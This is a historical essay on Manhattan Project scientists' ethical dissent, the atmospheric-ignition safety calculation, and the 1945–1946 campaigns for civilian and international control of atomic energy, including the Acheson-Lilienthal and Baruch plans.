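In July 1942, before the laboratory at Los Alamos existed, Oppenheimer brought a few theorists to Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would explode. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They soon began discussing a bigger weapon, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Teller realised that a bomb would also heat the surrounding air. If nuclei there began to fuse and the reaction spread, a single test could burn the planet's atmosphere.

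### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release about 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), roughly a tenth of the energy from one uranium fission. But nitrogen nuclei carry a strong positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speeds, which requires temperatures of billions of degrees.

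A fusion fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. In simplified form:

gain = ½ × *n*² × *r* × 17.7 MeV

loss = 343 × *n*² × *b*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit of volume, and *r* is how readily pairs of them fuse at a given temperature. The loss from a gas with one electron and one hydrogen nucleus per unit of volume is *b*. Nitrogen loses 343 times as much (7 × 7²) because it has seven electrons per nucleus and the loss rises with the square of the nuclear charge, which is also seven. Since *n*² appears on both lines, the density of the air cancels out and only the temperature matters. The safety factor is the loss divided by the gain, and the fire dies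 out as long as it is above 1.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in August 1946 in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every direct hit led to fusion. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the one result they found disquieting, that the safety factor fell to about 1.6 as the temperature rose. It reached that low point a little above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

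No bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The products of fusion would fly out of a small hot region before warming it, so a ball of air nearly 60 metres in radius would have to reach 10 MeV all at once. Heating just the nuclei in that ball would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of uranium. In the Hiroshima bomb, less than one kilogram underwent fission, or 1.38 per cent of 63.5 kilograms, by the figures in Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*. A larger fireball would also lose energy because radiation crossing it would collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy. The three physicists called this "a further safety factor", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

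The report still ended with a call for more work, because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. It was finished more than a year after the first test. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that the test had carried a greater risk than a future hydrogen bomb would, because in July the scientists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

The most famous part of the story is probably untrue. After the Berkeley meeting, Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the Met Lab, who was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Ord places it in the summer of 1942, which fits the other events better. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". He and Oppenheimer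 agreed that nobody must ever make atomic bombs unless the theorists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton. In her version, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe called the claim nonsense and said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much she interviewed him. The method in LA-602 could not have produced such odds, because it gives the ratio of two energy rates.

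Bethe was right about the physics, and says he "didn't believe it from the first minute". But the scientists also had to consider the chance that they had made a mistake. Ord credits them with taking the danger seriously and assigning excellent people to it. He regrets that secrecy ruled out outside review, that the reviewers wanted the bomb for their own country, and that a handful of people decided for everyone else. As a warning against trusting such calculations, he cites a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the predicted force because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert.

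An error that large could have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but the bomb would still have lacked the thousand tonnes of uranium needed for ignition. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans as they are. Ord's complaint about who decided is harder to answer. The public got no explanation until March 1946, when Bethe (1946) discussed the problem in the *Bulletin* because the navy was planning bomb tests at sea.

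### Why Joseph Rotblat left

As the war went on, some of the physicists became more troubled about what governments would do with a working bomb. They couldn't settle that question with a calculation, as they could the danger of igniting the air.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had begun work on the bomb in Liverpool because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. He reached Los Alamos early in 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the memoir he published in 1985, he writes that General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, came to dinner that March and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's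 room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, sometimes stayed to discuss a future arms race between East and West. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave.

Army security officers then accused him, in a thick file, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could disprove the conversations it described, but he had broken a security rule by visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe. They let him leave on the condition that he told nobody his reasons. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, Tola, who had stayed in Warsaw. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and a box containing all his papers disappeared on the way. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he learned the following March, from his brother-in-law's letter,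 that the Nazis had murdered Tola at the Belzec camp.

Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though "no less noble", in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. James Chadwick, who led the British team, saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Rotblat had also refused British citizenship because he meant to return to Poland after the war and rebuild science there. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his personal papers contradict some of what he wrote.

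Wartime papers that mention only personal reasons for leaving would be weak evidence against Rotblat's account, because that was the agreed cover story. His memory is easier to doubt. In 1985 he wrote that he could not vouch for Groves's exact words, but in a 1986 interview, which the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* draws on, he quoted Groves in a complete sentence. The substance is still believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge of the project.

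### What kept the others there

Rotblat asked colleagues, before he left and again much later, why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right, and that the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their political worries until peacetime. Others agreed that the work should have stopped once there was no German bomb to deter, but feared for their careers. He counted all these people as a minority with a social conscience, and thought the rest were content to let somebody else decide.

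This is one man's impression, but there is some support for it. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that Richard Feynman ruefully told the BBC he had forgotten, in the rush to finish, to think about why he joined. Robert Wilson, who led Rotblat's group, did call a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's effect on civilisation. Oppenheimer came and argued that the work should go on because the world had to learn about the weapon before the new United Nations took shape. Wilson was persuaded, but later regretted not walking out when Germany surrendered. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001), Rotblat himself put more weight on inertia, saying that people who had gone so far wanted to see the work finished.

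Writers often call Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The Department of Energy says only that he was the one scientist to leave Los Alamos for moral reasons during the war. That is plausible, though nobody can be sure. The whole project employed more than 100,000 people. If another scientist left for moral reasons but gave a false explanation, as Rotblat had to, the records would not show it.

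The claim also leaves out those who never joined. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, was a refugee in Sweden when the British asked her to come to America with their team. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb." As an X-ray technician in the First World War, she had seen what weapons did to people. *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) adds Max Born and Franco Rasetti. Born turned down the British project and advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to do the same, but Fuchs ignored the advice and became the Soviet Union's best-known atomic spy. Rasetti, a member of Fermi's old team in Rome, went to Quebec instead of joining.

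Watkins argues that the refusers were right because Germany never built a bomb, but they did not know that when they refused. A better defence is that Meitner and Born would not help to kill civilians on that scale whatever Germany did, which later events could not refute. The refusals did not slow the project in any way historians can detect, and not all of them lasted. *Obituary of Volney Colvin Wilson* (Schrader, 2006) describes how Wilson, a pacifist in Chicago, reported to Compton in 1940 that a chain reaction was feasible and then wanted nothing more to do with it. He worked on radar, which he saw as defensive, until Compton and the course of the war changed his mind. He joined the bomb project in January 1942 and later worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos.

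Some scientists got further by bargaining before they joined. The army at first wanted everyone at Los Alamos in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two leaders of American radar research, refused to work in a military laboratory, and Caltech's *The Manhattan Project* credits their reaction with making Oppenheimer and Groves reconsider. Rabi and Bacher had asked for something specific when Oppenheimer badly needed them, and the laboratory opened under civilian control. James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, joined the Met Lab only after Compton promised that he could put his views on using the bomb to someone at the highest level of government if America built it first. The promise gave Franck a hearing but did not oblige anyone to agree with him.

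### Bohr goes to the top

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, was the most famous physicist after Einstein. He thought the bomb would break up the wartime alliance and start an arms race unless the Western powers approached the Soviet Union about control before they used it. According to Byers, he wanted to share the technology openly with all nations, but his July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt was more cautious. It recommended approaching the Soviet Union early, which could be done without sharing technical details, and warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by a permanent danger to the world.

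Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took the idea to Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic and wanted to know what Churchill thought. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and Churchill reacted angrily. Roosevelt met Bohr in August and was friendly. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and signed a note rejecting the idea. They added that officials should look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

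Ord argues that the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know this. A frank approach might have shown some good faith, though it is hard to say how much that would have mattered to Stalin, who knew about the bomb and knew that his allies were hiding it from him.

Einstein heard of Bohr's failure and proposed that they contact leading scientists in other countries on their own. Bohr refused because he thought they should follow the wartime security rules.

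Szilard tried next, in March 1945, with a memorandum warning Roosevelt that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities in peacetime and set them off later, and that the long coastline made this almost impossible to prevent. Einstein wrote a letter to get Szilard an appointment, but the president died on 12 April without opening it. The new administration sent Szilard to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. Byrnes was worried about Soviet power in eastern Europe and, as Szilard remembered it, thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard told his companions afterwards that the world would be better off if he had become the American secretary of state and Byrnes a physicist in Hungary.

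### The Franck Report

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer formed its Scientific Panel. Compton told senior Met Lab staff about the committee and invited suggestions. Franck chaired a small group that responded with a report dated 11 June. The other members were Rabinowitch, Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson and J. C. Stearns.

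The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect America for long. Physicists everywhere had known the basic facts since 1939, and Soviet scientists were good enough to work out the rest. The United States could not expect to buy up the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union was so large that it probably had some. The report estimated that another country would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, while Groves thought it would take closer to twenty. The first Soviet test came four years later. Spies had helped, but historians usually put the time saved at only a year or two, so the report's estimate was a good one.

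The group expected an arms race to follow, with America at a disadvantage. A larger stockpile would not protect a country whose enemy had enough bombs to destroy its cities, and much of America's population and industry was in a few large cities. The group saw no technical defence. It thought only an international agreement, with inspection and strict tracking of uranium, could make anyone safe.

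The Franck Report argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would "sacrifice public support throughout the world, precipitate the race of armaments", and make an international agreement to control such weapons less likely. Other governments would hardly trust a proposal to ban the bomb from a country that had secretly prepared it and then suddenly used it. The report suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

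The group thought America might still use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration if Japan ignored an ultimatum and if the United Nations and the American public approved. But if there was little hope of an international agreement, they advised against even an early demonstration, because the arms race would start the morning after it. Their argument was almost entirely about consequences, and its weak point was a guess about how foreign governments would react.

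Compton sent the report to Stimson's office on 12 June with a covering note. It objected that Franck's group had failed to mention the lives the bomb might save, or the danger that without its use the world would have no proper warning of what another war would be like. Byers says the group had mentioned both points, and she is plainly right about the first, because they had written that a loss of trust might outweigh the saving of American lives. She suspects that Compton meant to blunt the report's effect. He may just have disagreed with it, but a busy reader would have seen his rebuttal first.

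### The Scientific Panel's reply

The four-member Scientific Panel answered on 16 June. It acknowledged that its colleagues disagreed about the first use of the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others wanted an attack designed to force a surrender. The panel was closer to the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

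There were practical reasons not to hold a demonstration. Only two bombs would be ready by early August. A failure in front of invited observers might encourage the Japanese. If America announced a target in Japan, the army there might shoot down the aircraft or move prisoners of war into the area. An explosion in a desert might not impress anyone in Tokyo. Later events gave this last point some support, because the Japanese government did not surrender after Hiroshima was destroyed. It surrendered only after the Soviet Union had declared war and a second city had been bombed, and even then some officers attempted a coup.

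Franck's group wanted the demonstration mainly to win trust for a postwar agreement, while the panel asked whether it would make Japan surrender. The panel did adopt a little of Bohr's idea by recommending that the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and invite suggestions for cooperation. But at the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman only mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

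The panel closed by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. That seems inconsistent with its recommendation of direct military use, which was a political and military judgement. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that the panel had known very little about the military situation in Japan. Franck's group had also denied being authorities on policy, but concluded that a few citizens who alone knew of a grave danger had a duty to speak.

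In any case, the most important advice had already gone to Truman. On 1 June, ten days before the date on the Franck Report, the Interim Committee had agreed that America should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. One member, Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, soon changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that Japan ought to have two or three days' warning.

### A poll in Chicago

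Groves and Compton wanted to know how widespread the unease was. On 12 July Farrington Daniels, who now directed the Met Lab, asked 150 of its scientists to choose one of five courses of action. The table shortens their wording slightly.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
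| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make a public demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nobody had explained what a "military demonstration in Japan" was. It could mean a bomb on an isolated naval base, or a bomb on a city followed by a pause. Compton reported the result of the vote on 24 July, said that he also preferred the most popular option, and treated it as consistent with the government's plans. Some who had voted for it were appalled when they heard about Hiroshima, because that was not what they had meant.

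Both sides can cite the same votes. The first three options, which all allowed full use of the bomb in the end, received 87 per cent of the votes, but 85 per cent went to options other than using the bomb to the greatest military effect. The participants had little time to think and no discussion beforehand. The poll is decent evidence that most Met Lab scientists wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb, but it does little to show that they approved of how the bomb was used.

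### Szilard's petition and Teller's reply

Szilard had meanwhile decided to petition the president. His first draft, of 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. He softened it to win more support. The final text, of 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard warned that the first country to use atomic energy for destruction might open the door to devastation on an unimaginable scale.

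Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final version of his petition. One was J. Ernest Wilkins Jr., a Black mathematician at the Met Lab. Science News' *Mathematician J. Ernest Wilkins Jr. was a Manhattan Project standout despite racism* describes his career. Scientists at Oak Ridge wrote their own petitions. Oppenheimer would not allow Szilard's to circulate among the people building the bomb at Los Alamos.

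Szilard had asked Teller to collect signatures for his petition at Los Alamos. Teller replied in early July 1945 that he had decided to do nothing. He said he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no amount of protest would save their souls. He did not believe that anyone could outlaw one particular weapon, and thought the only hope lay in getting rid of war. He argued that people had to learn the facts first, and that for this purpose "actual combat-use might even be the best thing". He did not think scientists were entitled to a say in how the country used the bomb just because they happened to have worked it out. But he did feel entitled to press for an end to secrecy, so that the public could take over the responsibility.

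Teller's letter shows the real disagreement more clearly than the panel's reply does. He and Franck both wanted the world to understand the bomb and fear another war. Franck thought destroying a city would undermine any agreement, while Teller thought it might frighten people into one, and neither had much evidence. Teller also assumed the public could decide about a weapon it would first hear of after a city had been destroyed. He later said he had been willing to circulate the petition until Oppenheimer talked him out of it, though the 1945 letter presents the reasons as his own. In 1962 he wrote that the surprise bombing had been unnecessary.

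The petition went to Compton on 19 July. He passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on 24 July, and Groves received it the next day, when the army issued the order to drop the bombs. Groves kept it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an aide filed it. Truman was away in Europe and never saw it.

By then Truman could have claimed to have met the petition's main condition. The Potsdam Declaration of 26 July published terms for Japan, and the Japanese prime minister dismissed them. But the declaration mentioned neither the bomb nor the future of the emperor, the issue on which the Japanese government most wanted an answer, so Szilard would probably not have accepted these as terms "in detail". In 1960 he said that a demonstration had never been the real issue for him, because he thought America could have ended the war by negotiating. Historians still disagree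 about whether it could have.

Nagamiya also describes a letter that three physicists from the bomb project, Luis Alvarez, Philip Morrison and Robert Serber, wrote to Ryokichi Sagane, a Japanese colleague they knew from Berkeley. They urged him to tell his government that more bombs would follow. Aircraft dropped copies over Nagasaki on 9 August, along with instruments to measure the blast.

### Dissent through official channels

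By the summer of 1945, the Chicago scientists had little work left to withhold. The Met Lab had solved its main problems by 1944, and Byers links this to the slower pace that gave its staff time to discuss the future. Los Alamos was still rushing to finish. If all seven members of Franck's committee had resigned in June, the bombs would probably have been ready in August anyway. A walkout in 1942 would have hurt the project far more, but the same people then feared a German bomb and wanted the project to succeed.

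Secrecy made it harder for the dissenters to organise. John Simpson, then a young physicist at the Met Lab, recalled that he and others his age did not know that Franck and Szilard were discussing the same questions. The army told them to meet only in twos and threes. Compton seems not to have told his staff that the Interim Committee would recommend immediate use of the bomb, although his brother Karl sat on the committee. The dissenters knew nothing of the intercepted messages in which Japanese diplomats discussed ending the war, so they had to argue about Japan's surrender without the most useful evidence.

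Their papers then had to pass through people who disagreed with them. In March 1945, Groves had noted that flinching from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. He was therefore unlikely to hurry a petition to the president.

Still, faster delivery probably would not have changed the decision. Bohr had spoken to both Roosevelt and Churchill in person, and they turned him down. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the project for the government, had suggested to Stimson that America might demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, and had argued for international control. So the scientists' main ideas had reached top officials, in some cases months before the Chicago scientists wrote them down. Those officials gave more weight to ending the war quickly and, in Byrnes's case,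 to gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

The dissenters could have broken the secrecy rules, as Einstein proposed. That would have been a serious crime in wartime, and a public warning might have helped Japan prepare. Szilard decided that it would matter if many scientists went "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bomb on moral grounds, even if they could not prevent it. But his petition was also secret. The government began to declassify it only in 1957, and the full text first appeared in a book in 1963.

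## 1945 to 1949: the scientists' campaign to control atomic energy

The bombing of Hiroshima made the Manhattan Project public, so its scientists could publicly debate questions they had previously raised only with officials. They formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites. On 30 November 1945 these groups founded a national body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which renamed itself the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in January 1946. By 1948 it had 20 local associations and 2,500 members. Like the Franck Report, it argued for international control of atomic energy.

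Between October and December 1945, about thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby. The historian Jessica Wang wrote that they "built influence in excess of their numbers". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) quote her in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, their study of lessons from the 1940s for governing other dangerous technologies.

In May 1946 Einstein and Szilard set up the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to raise money for the scientists' associations. Einstein chaired it, and half of its eight members had worked directly on the bomb. He sent prominent Americans a telegram asking for $200,000 for public education. In it he wrote a line that people still quote, "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking", and concluded that the world was drifting towards catastrophe. The committee passed what it raised to the FAS, the *Bulletin*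 and similar groups. It also published a list of facts that it said all scientists accepted, but the last item, that the only solution was international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war, was a political opinion.

### The May-Johnson bill and the McMahon Act

The campaign's first fight was over a domestic law. The Interim Committee, which had recommended using the bomb on Japan, had also drafted a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly as the May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence thought it acceptable.

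Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill. According to the Department of Energy, they objected that it kept nuclear research under military control, and they wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over. The American Physical Society writes that many physicists thought the bill threatened their entire discipline. Time's *The Guilty Men* describes scientists rushing from their laboratories into politics, some of them talking of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. Their protests flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, which began to rewrite the bill.

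Truman then withdrew his support. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement. After seven months of amendments, Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. The main clauses compare like this:

| Subject | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
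| Commission | Nine part-time members; military officers could serve | Five full-time civilian members |
| Daily management | An administrator, who could be an officer | A civilian general manager |
| Armed forces | Could hold posts inside the commission | Advise it through a Military Liaison Committee |
| Research | Commission controls work on all forms of atomic energy | Commission also supports independent research |
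| Penalties for revealing secrets | Up to 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine | Up to death, if the offender meant to injure the United States |

Groves preferred part-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would accept the job. The scientists feared that part-timers would leave the real power to an administrator who might well be a general. Their supporters presented the contest as civilians against soldiers, which was effective but too simple. The online article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the May-Johnson bill also provided for civilians.

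Opponents of army control were not always consistent about secrecy. Scientists told the public that there was no single "atomic secret" to protect, because the basic physics was in print and the hard part was industrial. But when the army published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, in August 1945, Szilard and others complained that it gave too much away. Zaidi and Dafoe say they complained partly to discredit the army's management. The complaint had some merit, because the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

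The scientists' campaign suffered a setback in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic information in Canada (see the last row of the table). Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the confidential source, though it could also have been someone in the FBI or the Justice Department. Truman had just written to McMahon, praising his hearings for helping people understand the problem (Truman Library, 1946). After the spy stories, Truman stopped pressing for civilian control. Time's *All Over Again* reported that the senators agreed only on keeping "the secret", whatever the scientists said about its existence.

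McMahon's original bill had stressed research and openness. The scientists had helped defeat another bill with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, but the act that passed allowed the death penalty. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes the heavy punishments to last-minute changes. In The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, the physicist Wendell Furry, just back from lobbying in Washington, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

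Although it began as a scientists' charter for openness, the Act also ended atomic cooperation with Britain, the United States' closest partner. It forbade exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to continue cooperating, but they had kept the agreement secret from most policymakers, and Truman ignored it when he found out. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, which it might have done even if cooperation had continued.

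Civilians did control the weapons at first. The Act let the president order the new Atomic Energy Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, but under Truman the commission kept almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military had nearly all of it. The Act did not say who could order the use of a nuclear weapon.

The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, found that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy and thought into the domestic law on atomic energy than into American plans for international control, although they cared more about international control.

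### A single owner for uranium

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal for it. Byrnes, now secretary of state, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer taught the others how atomic energy worked, then drafted most of their report, which they finished in March 1946.

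*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, starts from a problem with inspection. If every country promised not to make bombs but kept its own mines, reactors and separation plants, finding a uranium mine would not show an inspector that a country had broken its promise, because mining would be legal. The inspector would have to follow the ore through every later stage and prove that somebody was diverting part of it. The consultants thought this hopeless if rival nations ran the plants and the inspectors did nothing but inspect.

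They proposed making the dangerous operations themselves illegal for everyone except an international Atomic Development Authority. It would work as follows:

- The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, another metal from which reactors can make bomb material. It would run the mines and refineries and keep searching for new deposits.
- It would build and operate the plants that make bomb material, including those at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
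- It would do its own research, even on explosives, so that no government could discover a new route to a bomb before the Authority knew about it.
- Countries and companies could run research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually generate power, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority.

Under these rules, any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation, so an inspector who found one would not need to ask what it was for. The consultants admitted that camouflage might make any single site hard to find. But a bomb programme needs a long series of large and unusual installations, from the mine to the weapon, and they thought nobody could hide them all. Separation plants, for example, use enormous amounts of electricity, and the Authority would know a lot about power supplies because it would be producing and licensing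 power.

The plan depended on uranium being, as far as anyone knew, essential to large-scale production of bomb material. If materials as common as clay or iron had worked, the Authority could not have controlled production by owning the supply. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants in their territory, no country would start with a decisive lead.

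Parts of the report were weaker. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element that would make it unusable in bombs and be hard to remove. The report conceded that a country with enough skill could reverse this, and a later clarification said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea misguided. That is a little harsh for uranium, since fuel containing enough uranium-238 can't be used in a bomb until it is enriched, but plutonium offered no such protection. The consultants also left open what would happen to America's existing bombs, probably on purpose, because some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted the United Nations to have them.

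The greater difficulty was access, because the Authority's geologists would need to enter any region of any country and return when they learned something new. Without that access, the warning signs would be much harder to detect. The Soviet Union built an entire bomb programme in the next three years, and the date of its first test surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

### Baruch at the United Nations

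Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He opened the talks on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates, as Williams (2005) quotes him, that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority but made several changes:

- He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The original enforcement plan, as Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it, had relied on openness and cooperation.
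- No country could use its Security Council veto to block that punishment. (The five permanent members of the council, including the Soviet Union, can each veto its decisions.)
- A survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, would come first.
- Private companies would keep mining and refining, and the Authority would own only activities that were dangerous to world security.

The last change, allowing private mines, damaged the mechanism most, because finding a mine would no longer show that anybody was cheating. But most of the argument was about the veto, which several of Baruch's critics considered irrelevant. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the United Nations would already be over, and the other members would have to decide whether to go to war, which no veto could prevent.

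Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have had to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union not to build one.

The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were understandable. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch, he said, wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Inspectors could also locate factories for American bombers to target. Soviet officials expected the United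 States and its allies to dominate any United Nations agency.

On 30 December 1946 the commission completed its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council*, which broadly followed the American proposal. Ten members voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention amounted to a refusal. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, the talks continued without result until the Soviet test, and the commission ended in 1952.

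### Could any plan have succeeded?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) calls the American proposal an early and serious attempt. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite calls it an obvious propaganda ploy. Each description fits some of the people involved. Oppenheimer and Lilienthal meant what they wrote. Baruch thought his terms were the most America could safely offer, and he was content with no deal because America would stay ahead in atomic weapons. Truman had also lost interest by the middle of 1946.

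Stalin was even less likely to agree. He had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945 and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the effort would have failed even if some of the causes had been absent. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They can imagine success only under very different conditions, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries starting with equal forces.

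Zaidi and Dafoe, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, drew nine lessons for people who want to control other powerful technologies. The most encouraging lesson is that a proposal normally seen as naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has recently failed. In 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, formally offered to give it up. But the coalition behind such an offer will include people with different motives. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy away from Congress. Hard-headed supporters like him often hold important offices, and they are quick to leave the coalition. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials close to retirement, citing Stimson, who made his plea for international control just before he left the cabinet in September 1945.

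Another lesson is that secrecy gave Groves great power over people who could not check what he told them. His forecast that a Soviet bomb was some twenty years away rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss. Secrecy hurt even military planning. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the public can push governments towards cooperation but is easy to alarm, that policy is mostly improvised, and that a workable agreement is hard to reach even with goodwill. Negotiating is also risky, because a country may reveal something useful to its rival and get nothing back.

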